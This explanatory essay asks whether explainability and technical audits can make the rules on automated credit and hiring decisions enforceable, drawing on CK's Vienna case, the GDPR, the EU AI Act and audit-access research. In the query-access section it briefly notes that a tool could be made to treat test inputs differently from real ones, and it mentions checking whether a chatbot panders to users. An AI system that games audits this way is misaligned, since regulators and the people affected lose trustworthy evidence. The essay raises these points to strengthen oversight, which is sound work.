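# Can explainability and technical audit make the law on automated decisions enforceable?

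## What the law requires of automated decisions and why it is hard to check

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or help people decide, matters such as who gets credit, a job interview or a public benefit. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require such systems to be accurate and free of unlawful discrimination. Some also require companies to document their systems, keep people in charge of them and explain the outcome to the person it affects. Two kinds of technical work are relevant to enforcing these laws: explainability research, which looks for ways to state why a model produced a particular output, and technical audits, which use tests, data, records or inspection of the model to establish whether a claim about a system is true. Many of the laws do not specify how regulators should use either one, and this omission was the central issue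 in a dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract.

### The Vienna phone contract

A mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's later judgment in the dispute. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour.

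That decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so. It said Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although the company had supplied nothing new since the decision. CK sued again. The Administrative Court of Vienna then had to determine exactly what the company would have to hand over, and it appointed an expert to draw up a list.

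The expert wanted CK to have her own data as the company had processed them, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (so that, say, every age from 30 to 39 counts alike). With these she could redo the sum. If the company had really averaged *k* factors with equal weights, her score would be

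*s* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ) / *k*

and she could see whether the figures added up. But they would also add up under an invented formula, provided someone had fitted it to her score, because any number of formulas pass through a single point. So the expert asked for one more thing: a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after CK's. Given enough of the data behind those scores, a false formula would have to reproduce all of them too, which is far harder to arrange.

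The Vienna court had reason to doubt the information CK received. That information, including her score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling that the operator acted on had treated her as a bad risk for 10 euros a month. The two results can hardly have come from the same calculation. The court reasoned that if the law gave her no way to test what the company told her, her right of access would be "meaningless and useless", since any company could then supply incorrect information. It asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can determine that it is accurate.

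The Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after the decision that CK was trying to enforce. She has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be enough. To address the contradiction in her papers, the company must explain how the real profiling produced the real outcome. If a company believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.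 An Austrian rule that excluded access as a matter of course whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

The word "actually" means the explanation must be true, which is a gain for people in CK's position. The ruling is less helpful on how anyone could check that it is. The Court combined the question about verification with two others and answered mostly in terms of intelligibility. It allowed authorities and courts to see the disputed material, but asked them to balance secrecy against access and set out no method for testing whether the explanation matches the calculation. The ruling also fits awkwardly with the expert's list, because a checker most needs the formula that would only confuse CK, and the short, plain account that suits CK proves very little by itself.

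### Models, decisions and three kinds of opacity

A scoring system is a mathematical function *f* that takes a list of facts *x* about an applicant (age, address, payment history) and returns a number *f*(*x*). The lender picks a threshold *t*, accepts the applicant if *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* and refuses otherwise. In an old-fashioned scorecard, a clerk could calculate *f*(*x*) by adding up points by hand. In many current systems, a computer has fitted *f* to the records of past applicants, and *f* may contain thousands or millions of numerical parameters that need not correspond to anything a loan officer would recognise.

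Explaining a decision means showing why *f* gave one applicant a particular score. Methods include SHAP values, which divide the score among the input features, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Auditing a system means examining how *f* behaves across everyone it scores, and whether the data and threshold behind it are sound. Doing one of these doesn't accomplish the other. If a lender truthfully tells an applicant that her postcode lowered her score, she learns something about her own refusal, but not whether the system refuses women more often than men who repay equally well. An auditor might establish that it does not, without learning why she was refused.

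In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a scholar of information technology, distinguished three reasons why outsiders may not understand a model. The owner may keep it secret, the outsiders may lack the training to understand it, or the model may be so complex that even a trained person with full access cannot trace how its inputs combine into its output. A system is usually called a "black box" when people can observe its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other, whether because of secrecy, complexity or both.

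These call for different remedies. An order to disclose deals with secrecy, and a court that lacks expertise can hire an expert, as the Vienna court did. CK's case seems to have involved almost only these two problems, since a competent statistician could quickly understand a formula with equal weights. Complexity is harder to deal with because disclosure does not remove it. A company may in good faith give every parameter to an expert in the field who still cannot put into words what the model did.

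### The duties in Europe

CK relied on two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the preamble that guides interpretation but does not bind by itself, and lawyers had long disagreed over whether the GDPR contained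 a right to one. The Court of Justice of the EU settled that point in CK's favour, because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. In *SCHUFA Holding*, decided in 2023, the same Court held that a credit agency's production of a score is itself the automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender has the final say.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mainly regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are either intended for use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring or public benefits, or serve as safety components of regulated products under Annex I. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system to make or support decisions,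 has fewer duties.

Articles 9 to 15 contain the core requirements:

- Article 9: a process for managing risks throughout the life of the system.
- Article 10: standards for training and testing data, including an examination for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Articles 11 and 12: technical documentation, and automatic logs of events while the system runs.
- Article 13: enough transparency for the deployer to interpret the output and use it properly.
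- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system effectively.
- Article 15: an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Under Annex IV, the provider must document the general logic of the system, its main design choices, what it optimises for, where the training data came from, and how the system was tested, with dated and signed test reports. Under Article 86, if a deployer's decision significantly affects a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that an Annex III system played and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions in which a human took part.

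Most of these requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of Articles 9 to 15 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the postponement as the regulation's most consequential change. According to the recitals, the dates were moved because the technical standards setting out how providers can comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them.

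It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The recital on dates postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it kept the general date of 2 August 2026. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed, so a company that received a request before that article took effect could argue that Article 86 did not yet cover its system.

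A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep supplying the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A credit-scoring product that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 9 to 15 for years.

The omnibus changed the content of the duties much less than the dates on which they apply. Smaller companies may now use a simplified documentation form, which the outside bodies that assess some systems must accept. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance and give authorities what they need to assess it. A new Article 4a, which takes over a provision previously in Article 10, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It extends that permission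 to deployers and to providers of other systems, without obliging them to use it. The permission is useful because comparing how a system treats two groups requires knowing who belongs to each.

### Whether Article 22 has changed

As of late November 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR had not been amended. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it in a separate Digital Omnibus on data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from its present form, a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, which EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. However, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, included a recital allowing a company to fully automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. This would loosen the exception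 for decisions necessary for a contract, because "necessary" could otherwise be read to mean that only a machine could make the decision.

A draft report by two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to a law firm's bulletin, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

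The package could also restrict access requests that serve purposes beyond data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. For anyone trying to check a system from outside, this may matter more than the part on Article 22, because access requests are one of the few ways an individual can get evidence without waiting for a regulator. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, on the news site netzpolitik.org, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments hypothetically to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims. In one of them, six Uber drivers had used their access rights to learn how the platform's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case,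 to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. The researchers expect such results to become harder to obtain. Their warning is informed but uncertain, since they work for a trade union body and were predicting how courts would read a text that is still under negotiation.

### The duty of American lenders

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law of the 1970s, and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a rejected credit applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot simply reply that the applicant fell short of its minimum score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. This is close to the European standard of principles "actually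 applied", and the requirement applies whether a person or a program made the decision. But, as in Europe, an applicant who reads "length of employment" on a refusal letter cannot tell whether it affected the decision.

### The gap between naming a result and establishing it

Each of these provisions requires a result: a true explanation, appropriate accuracy or effective human oversight. To enforce the provision, someone must be able to establish whether the company achieved that result, and they need evidence that would look different if it had not. What CK first received was not such evidence, because the words "equal weighting" would look the same whether or not they described the calculation. She had evidence of a problem only because the company sent her a favourable score that conflicted with the refusal. Had it sent a false explanation that agreed with the refusal, she would probably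 have had no case to bring.

Each duty is hard to check for a different reason. A requirement of "appropriate" accuracy sets no number, so somebody has to choose a measure and a threshold before testing. Checking an explanation of the principles "actually applied" requires some view of the real calculation. Checking compliance with a ban on discrimination requires figures on outcomes by group, which the lender may never have collected. A few laws prescribe the check itself, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools. The GDPR and Regulation B prescribe no check, and the AI Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards that are late.

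One view is that such duties are empty until methods of verification exist. The Vienna court took this view of the right of access. The argument, which also applies to documentation and testing, is about incentives. A truthful explanation of a complicated model costs more to produce than a plausible one. If regulators cannot tell them apart, the company that does the honest work pays for it and gets nothing in return, and over time the law will mostly produce paperwork. The AI Act is vulnerable to this problem because the providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit scoring and hiring, carry out their own conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes before sale or use whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The EU's decision to postpone the duties because the standards were not ready also gives the argument some support, although the recitals refer to costs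 and legal certainty and do not state that the duties would have meant nothing.

The opposing view is that the law has always governed decision-makers whose thinking it cannot inspect, such as loan officers. When a rejected job applicant alleges discrimination, courts look at statistics and at how the employer treated comparable people. Under EU equality law, once the claimant has established facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Legislatures can also forbid a use outright, make someone liable for the harm, or guarantee an appeal to a human being, and none of these measures requires an explanation of how the first decision-maker reached its decision. The legal system already functions even though people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable. On this view, CK never needed the formula. Dun & Bradstreet bears the burden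 of demonstrating its compliance with the GDPR, and its inability to substantiate what it had told her should have been enough.

This second position is persuasive for duties about outcomes. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men, a court can act without knowing which parameter is responsible. The position is much weaker for duties about reasons, because nobody can tell from approval rates whether a particular refusal letter is true. Compared with a person, a scoring function is also harder to check in one way and easier in another. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer, who has a job to lose and may not want to lie under oath, but can't do the same with a scoring function. However, a tester can submit the same application to a scoring function ten thousand times with one field altered, which would be impractical with a loan officer.

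Indirect tools, such as shifting the burden of proof or comparing groups, also require evidence. The burden shifts only after the claimant has produced some evidence, and a comparison requires records of both groups. Most people refused because of a score have no evidence except the refusal, so even a regulator who never intends to inspect the model has to decide which facts would count as a breach and who must keep records of them.

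## Turning legal duties into checks and records

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a credit-scoring system to have "appropriate" accuracy, but no one can check whether it does until someone replaces "appropriate" with a number.

Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article by auditors, describes a fictional lender, SmartLoan. Its software uses an applicant's income, fixed expenses, debts and payment behaviour to estimate the risk that they will not repay. If the risk is low enough, the software approves the loan. Otherwise it refuses the loan or passes the application to an employee. SmartLoan developed the software for its own use, so the company is both provider and deployer.

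### From "appropriate" to a pass mark

The table turns the duty into a check that SmartLoan could fail. The figures are invented.

| Step | SmartLoan's version | What the AI Act settles |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model catches most people who would default and refuses few who would repay | Accuracy must suit the intended purpose |
| Metric | Share of defaulters refused; share of good borrowers refused | The provider must choose the metrics, declare them and justify them |
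| Population | Everyone who applies for a consumer loan, in total and by group | The provider must report accuracy overall and for specific groups |
| Threshold | At least 55% of defaulters, at most 8% of good borrowers | **No number.** The provider must choose one before testing |
| Evidence | A test of model version 4.2 on loans it was not trained on | Dated and signed test reports |
| Person responsible | The head of credit risk, who signs the report and can withdraw the model | The provider, and whoever signs |

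Suppose SmartLoan once lent to 10,000 people without consulting the model, and 500 of them defaulted. Run on the same people afterwards, the model would have refused 1,000, of whom 300 had defaulted and 700 had repaid. The most familiar measure of accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. The model scores 91%, because it would have correctly refused 300 people who defaulted and approved 8,800 who repaid. Approving everybody would have scored higher, at 95%, because 9,500 people repaid.

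The model looks better on the chosen metrics. It catches 300 of 500 defaulters (60%) and refuses 700 of 9,500 good borrowers (7.4%), so it passes. An applicant might prefer another measure, the share of refused people who would have repaid, which is 70%.

The population is harder to deal with than the table suggests, because a lender normally finds out whether someone repays only after lending to them, so SmartLoan would not learn about the 700. It could lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects, or check whether rejected applicants repaid other lenders. If it does neither, its accuracy figures cover only the people it approved and cannot reveal wrongful refusals.

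Then comes the threshold, where the Act leaves the choice entirely open. If SmartLoan had set the first pass mark at 65% instead of 55%, the same model would have failed, and nothing in the wording of Article 15 favours one number over the other. Statistics cannot decide it either, because the answer depends on whose losses count. Take the cut-off at which SmartLoan refuses a loan. If it earns *g* on a loan that the borrower repays and loses *l* on a default, it makes money by refusing anyone whose risk of default *p* satisfies

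*p* > *g* / (*g* + *l*)

With *g* = €400 and *l* = €3,600, the cut-off is 10%. This formula leaves out the harm to a good borrower who is refused a loan. If that harm is also valued at €400, adding it to *g* raises the cut-off to 800 / 4,400, or about 18%. Applicants with an estimated risk between 10% and 18% are refused under the first cut-off but get a loan under the second, although the model's estimates are the same.

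### A map from requirements to checks

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) attempted this kind of translation for the high-risk requirements as a whole. They grouped the legal obligations under eleven headings, seven from a European Commission expert group's ethics guidelines and four they added: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They then split the headings into 48 smaller requirements and looked for ways to verify each one, drawing mainly on international standards, GDPR practice and a professional audit manual. Where these gave no technical procedure, they turned to the research literature.

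The result is a list of 66 verification activities. The researchers label 53 of them as controls, which check that a procedure, document or safeguard exists, and 13 as tests, which measure how the system behaves. Five of the tests concern technical robustness, and none cover human oversight, accountability, quality management or record-keeping.

For some of these headings, the lack of a test is unavoidable. Running the software will not show whether a company has made someone responsible for it. But an auditor could test human oversight by planting wrong scores among real ones and counting how many the staff catch. The mapping instead has the auditor confirm that a manual override exists and assess whether operators can supervise the system. The lack of a test here probably has more to do with the researchers' sources than with any real obstacle to testing.

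Several of the 13 tests are also less demanding than their labels imply. In one, the auditor verifies that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups, but a lender with terrible results on those metrics would still pass. In another, the auditor verifies that the system gives understandable explanations using a recognised technique, but not that the explanations are true, which was the deciding issue in CK's case. The only activity devoted to accuracy is a review of calibration, which means whether the model's predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of default, about 100 of them should default. A model that gave every SmartLoan applicant the average risk of 5% would be well calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

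The researchers tried the mapping on software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. Some of the published entries record work already done, such as an evaluation under heavy simulated network traffic. Others are instructions, such as one to document who may authorise deployment. None records a check that the system failed, and the paper does not compare the verdicts of two assessors working independently. The trial shows that people can fill in the mapping for a real product, but it is still unknown whether the mapping would expose a bad one. The researchers present it as a shared reference to build on and do not claim that it is complete.

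### Who carries out the check

Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, and no outsider has to read the technical file before a system is used. The Act calls this procedure internal control, and Annex VI sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical file against the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database.

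Notified bodies, which member states designate, carry out outside assessments. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessment. Their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the Act. Otherwise, they must go to a notified body. Existing product law determines how AI in regulated products such as medical devices or toys is assessed. Some manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow the relevant standards, but this does not take a product out of the high-risk category under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

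The Act provides less outside checking than it may appear to. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies as evaluating hiring and education systems, but the Act leaves that evaluation to the systems' providers. The same chapter notes that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Under the Act's recitals, outside assessment should be limited at first because professional certifiers' experience is in product safety. That is a reasonable argument about capacity, but the arrangement lets the company that chooses SmartLoan's pass mark also decide whether SmartLoan has met it.

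A signature on the declaration does not show who made that choice either. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors begin with a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. The assessors interview those people about whether they did their part, and examine the data, models and test results. The researchers applied the method to a document-tagging tool in a private company and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. The researchers found the method usable and good at finding problems specific to each system, but this is early evidence because they ran both trials themselves.

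### The late standards

Harmonised standards could leave providers with fewer of these decisions to make. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews whether each text accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's standardisation request limits that presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

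CEN and CENELEC were originally due to deliver their AI standards by April 2025, but the deadline later moved to August 2026. To save time, they decided that an AI standard could skip its final formal vote if the earlier consultation, called the enquiry, had a positive outcome. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments made during the enquiry then have to wait for the standard's next version. A standard could therefore take effect with known objections unanswered. The two organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary.

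CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems, and brings a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports. That is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it announces that "This standard changes everything". SmartLoan could follow such procedures faithfully and still choose a pass mark of 55% or 35%.

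Standards more closely related to the checks are further behind. A draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May. A draft on logging entered its enquiry the same month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027. EN 18286 took effect three months after adoption, so the logging standard could be ready in time if it stays on schedule. However, the programme has already missed two deadlines.

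The duties take effect on fixed dates set by the omnibus, whether or not standards have been published, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If standards aren't published, the Commission may write its own "common specifications". If neither exists in time, each provider will have to describe its own solution. Two lenders could then report accuracy figures that nobody can compare, and a supervisor who thinks SmartLoan's pass mark is too low would have to argue the point from first principles.

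The auditors writing in Compact, whose profession would get the work, think auditors should go ahead anyway. They note that the existing international standards, ISO 42001 and ISO 42006, concern a company's management of AI and cannot by themselves provide the assurance the AI Act requires for a particular system. They would review the organisation, test the model directly and use professional judgement to select the criteria. This is sensible advice for a lender that wants to find its own mistakes, but it is a weaker basis for enforcement because a lender could choose an auditor with more lenient criteria. The article acknowledges that adaptable criteria may produce inconsistent audits and recommends recognised frameworks as a remedy.

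Even standards that are published on time may not set the threshold a system must meet. EN 18286 and the draft standard on logging are written for every sector, including exam grading and lending, so they are unlikely to specify how many creditworthy applicants a lender may reject. Where standards do set such limits, it matters who takes part in writing them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

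### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to document its choices in a technical file before the system goes on sale or into use, and the provider must keep the file for ten years afterwards. Annex IV requires the file to contain the design, data and test information described earlier. It must also cover the system's version and its relation to previous versions, its accuracy for specific groups, its foreseeable unintended outcomes, the changes made over its lifetime and the reasons for the chosen metrics. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements.

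An auditor can use a good file to work out which version of SmartLoan's model was in use in a given month, what data SmartLoan trained it on and who signed off the tests. The dates can also show whether SmartLoan defined its pass mark before testing, as Article 9 requires. If SmartLoan fixed the 55% mark the day after a test came back at 60%, it did not meet that requirement.

All of this is the provider's own account. An auditor can find contradictions in a file, but a consistent file may describe a model that SmartLoan does not use, or training data cleaner than the real data. Honest providers also produce poor files. According to Verma and colleagues, developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional because they move quickly between projects, and poor logging adds to the problem. To establish that a file is true, an auditor needs evidence from outside it, and may have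 to inspect the data and code.

### The log of a contested refusal

While the file describes the system in general, a log records what happened on a particular occasion. Article 12 requires a system to log events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The Act lists minimum log fields, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, so a credit provider must work out for itself which fields it needs.

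Suppose that in March 2028 a woman earning €2,900 a month applies to SmartLoan, which refuses her. SmartLoan tells her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €500 more. She complains that the company must have got her income wrong. SmartLoan replies that its data were correct and that an employee reviewed the decision. To settle the dispute, an auditor would need roughly these entries:

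| Log field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application number and time | No. 48213, 6 March, 14:01:52 | Which decision is in dispute |
| Version | Model 4.2, cut-off 10% | Which rule SmartLoan applied |
| Inputs as the model received them | Income €2,400, plus debts, expenses and payment record | Which facts the model used |
| Source of each input | Income: outside data supplier | Where an error came in |
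| Output | Default risk 13%, refuse | Whether the score led to the refusal |
| Explanation sent | "€500 more a month" | What SmartLoan told her |
| Human action | Reviewer 17 opened the case at 14:02:10 and confirmed the refusal at 14:02:14 | Whether a person took part |

She was right about her income. SmartLoan had replaced the figure she gave with an outdated one from a data supplier, and without the source field the auditor might have concluded that she had mistyped it. The record also needs the model version, because if SmartLoan has since moved to model 4.3, running her application through the current system would not show how the earlier version scored it. If SmartLoan had bought the model, the score might be in the model supplier's log and the reviewer's action in SmartLoan's case software, so both would need to carry the same application number.

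With these entries and a working copy of version 4.2, the auditor can replay the decision. Running the model on the logged inputs *x* should produce the logged score, *f*₄.₂(*x*) = 13%. Changing only the income to €2,900 should bring the risk below 10%, if what SmartLoan told her was true. If both results hold, she was refused the loan because of the wrong income figure.

A matching replay shows only that the archived model, inputs and score agree with one another, which they also would if SmartLoan had altered all of them together. The tamper-evident logs that Buscemi and colleagues include among their controls make later changes visible, but cannot reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it. The four seconds recorded in the human-action field are hardly enough time to read an application, which would support an argument that the decision was in substance automated and fell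 under Article 22 of the GDPR. But if the reviewer had kept the case open for ten minutes, the log would not show whether she spent them thinking about it.

The replay also doesn't explain the score, since it reproduces the 13% without showing why this income, these debts and this payment record lead to it. An auditor can read the reason from a points table, but not from a model with millions of parameters, even if the log and the file are both complete.

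The log may also be deleted before anyone asks for it. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law requires, which can mean keeping them longer. In a dispute as long as CK's, a company bound only by the six-month minimum could lawfully have deleted the other applicants' scores before the Vienna court appointed the expert who asked for them.

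## What an auditor must be able to see

An auditor can use a log to settle a dispute only if she is allowed to read it. The same is true of the model and its data, so her access limits which accusations against the system she can prove.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding evidence, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. The paper puts source code in this last group, although an auditor will often need to read it alongside the parameters.

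Suppose a haulage company buys a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and rejects everyone who scores below 60. Several rejected applicants had spent a year or two out of work, mostly to look after children, and suspect that the tool marks them down for it. More women than men take such breaks, so a penalty could be indirect sex discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

### One suspicion at each level of access

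At the lowest level, the auditor can submit CVs and see which ones the tool accepts. She takes 100 real CVs, adds an eighteen-month gap to a copy of each, and submits both versions. If the tool accepts an original and rejects its copy, the change probably caused the rejection. (She can submit the same CV twice to check that the answers don't vary at random.)

But she could easily miss the penalty this way. Suppose a gap lowers a CV's score by four points and the original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Only CVs that scored between 60 and 64 drop below the pass mark, so the decision changes in about four of the 100 pairs. In the rest, the gap seems to make no difference. If the vendor also lets her see the scores, the four-point drop appears in almost every pair.

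An auditor would also find it hard to vary a gap by itself. The years since someone graduated equal the years they worked plus the years they didn't, so a copy with a gap must show either less experience or an earlier graduation date. The auditor should try both. If the score falls each time, people with breaks score lower than others of the same age and others with the same experience, which may be enough for a discrimination claim. The auditor still would not know whether the model responds to the gap itself or to some combination of age and experience.

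An auditor who has only the records of past applications is worse off. She can compare applicants with and without gaps, but they will differ in other ways too. New York City's rules on hiring audits normally require this kind of data and allow test data only where there is too little historical data, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the tool.

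If the auditor has the parameters and code, it may be obvious how a gap in a CV affects the score. If the tool is a points table, she can look up the line that deducts four points for a gap. A neural network that reads the CV as text has no such line, but she can use its gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes inside the model, to search for CVs on which a gap lowers the score most. She can also train a simple classifier to predict from the network's internal activity whether a CV contained a gap. If a good classifier cannot tell CVs with gaps from those without, the model probably isn't using the gap. If it can, information about the gap is present in the model but might not affect the score. Casper and colleagues suggest a similar test for whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views.

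The code might also show that the fault lies outside the model. A separate filter could be discarding CVs with long gaps before they reach the model. An auditor who can only query the system sees the combined result, and might tell the vendor to retrain a model that had nothing wrong with it.

The training data and development records are evidence of how the penalty arose and who knew about it. They might show that the tool learned from the decisions of recruiters who rarely hired people with gaps, or that the vendor found the problem in its own tests and sold the tool anyway. An auditor should also check what the vendor trained the tool to predict. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in one of the objectives behind its News Feed, which ended up promoting emotional posts. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and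 the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective earlier could at least have asked about the weighting. If the haulage company's tool predicts who will stay in a job for five years, its developers should have expected it to favour people who had never stopped working.

### Whether queries are enough

Cen and Alur argue that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit because it produces evidence about the system itself, while training data and development methods are only evidence of how developers built it. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy or fairness, so a shortage of career breaks among the successful candidates in the training data is only a clue to how the model treats them. Queries also reveal little about trade secrets, and an auditor can run them before the system is deployed and repeat them after the vendor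 changes the model.

They also compare querying an AI system with auditing human recruiters, who could rate test applications more generously than real ones. They write that an AI system's answers are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This claim is too strong, because it holds only if the auditor queries the version that real applicants face, with the same settings, and the vendor has not made the tool treat test CVs differently.

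Casper and colleagues object that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. One such assumption is that the test CVs are a random sample of the CVs that real applicants send. If the tool penalises gaps for a share *p* of applicants, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

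*p* = 3 / *n*

After testing 1,000 pairs and finding no penalty, the auditor can be 95% confident that the penalty affects fewer than 0.3% of applicants. Among 100,000 applicants, almost 300 could still be penalized, and they could all be people who described their parental leave in Portuguese. An auditor with white-box access has a better chance of finding such a group because she can search for it directly.

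Much of the evidence in their paper comes from attacks on image and language models, where one rare input that defeats a safeguard may be enough to cause serious harm. A hiring tool's four-point deduction for everyone with a gap is much easier to detect. If an auditor suspects such a deduction, Cen and Alur seem to be right that queries that return scores would settle the factual question, and more cheaply than inspecting the model. But queries are a poor way to rule out a penalty that affects a few unusual applicants, and they cannot establish what the vendor knew.

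Cen and Alur accept most of this. They say that black-box audits cannot reveal developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. But they disagree with Casper and colleagues about where to start. Casper and colleagues want deeper access for any audit meant to be rigorous, whereas Cen and Alur want the auditor to work out what access she needs by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. She starts from a legal presumption, for instance that the tool does not penalise career breaks, decides how often she can tolerate a wrong verdict, and then calculates what evidence would overturn the presumption. The method is clear, and courts would find it familiar, but it works only for faults that somebody has already thought of. An auditor who had never considered career breaks might come across them in the vendor's internal test reports, so she should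 be allowed to read those before she designs her own tests.

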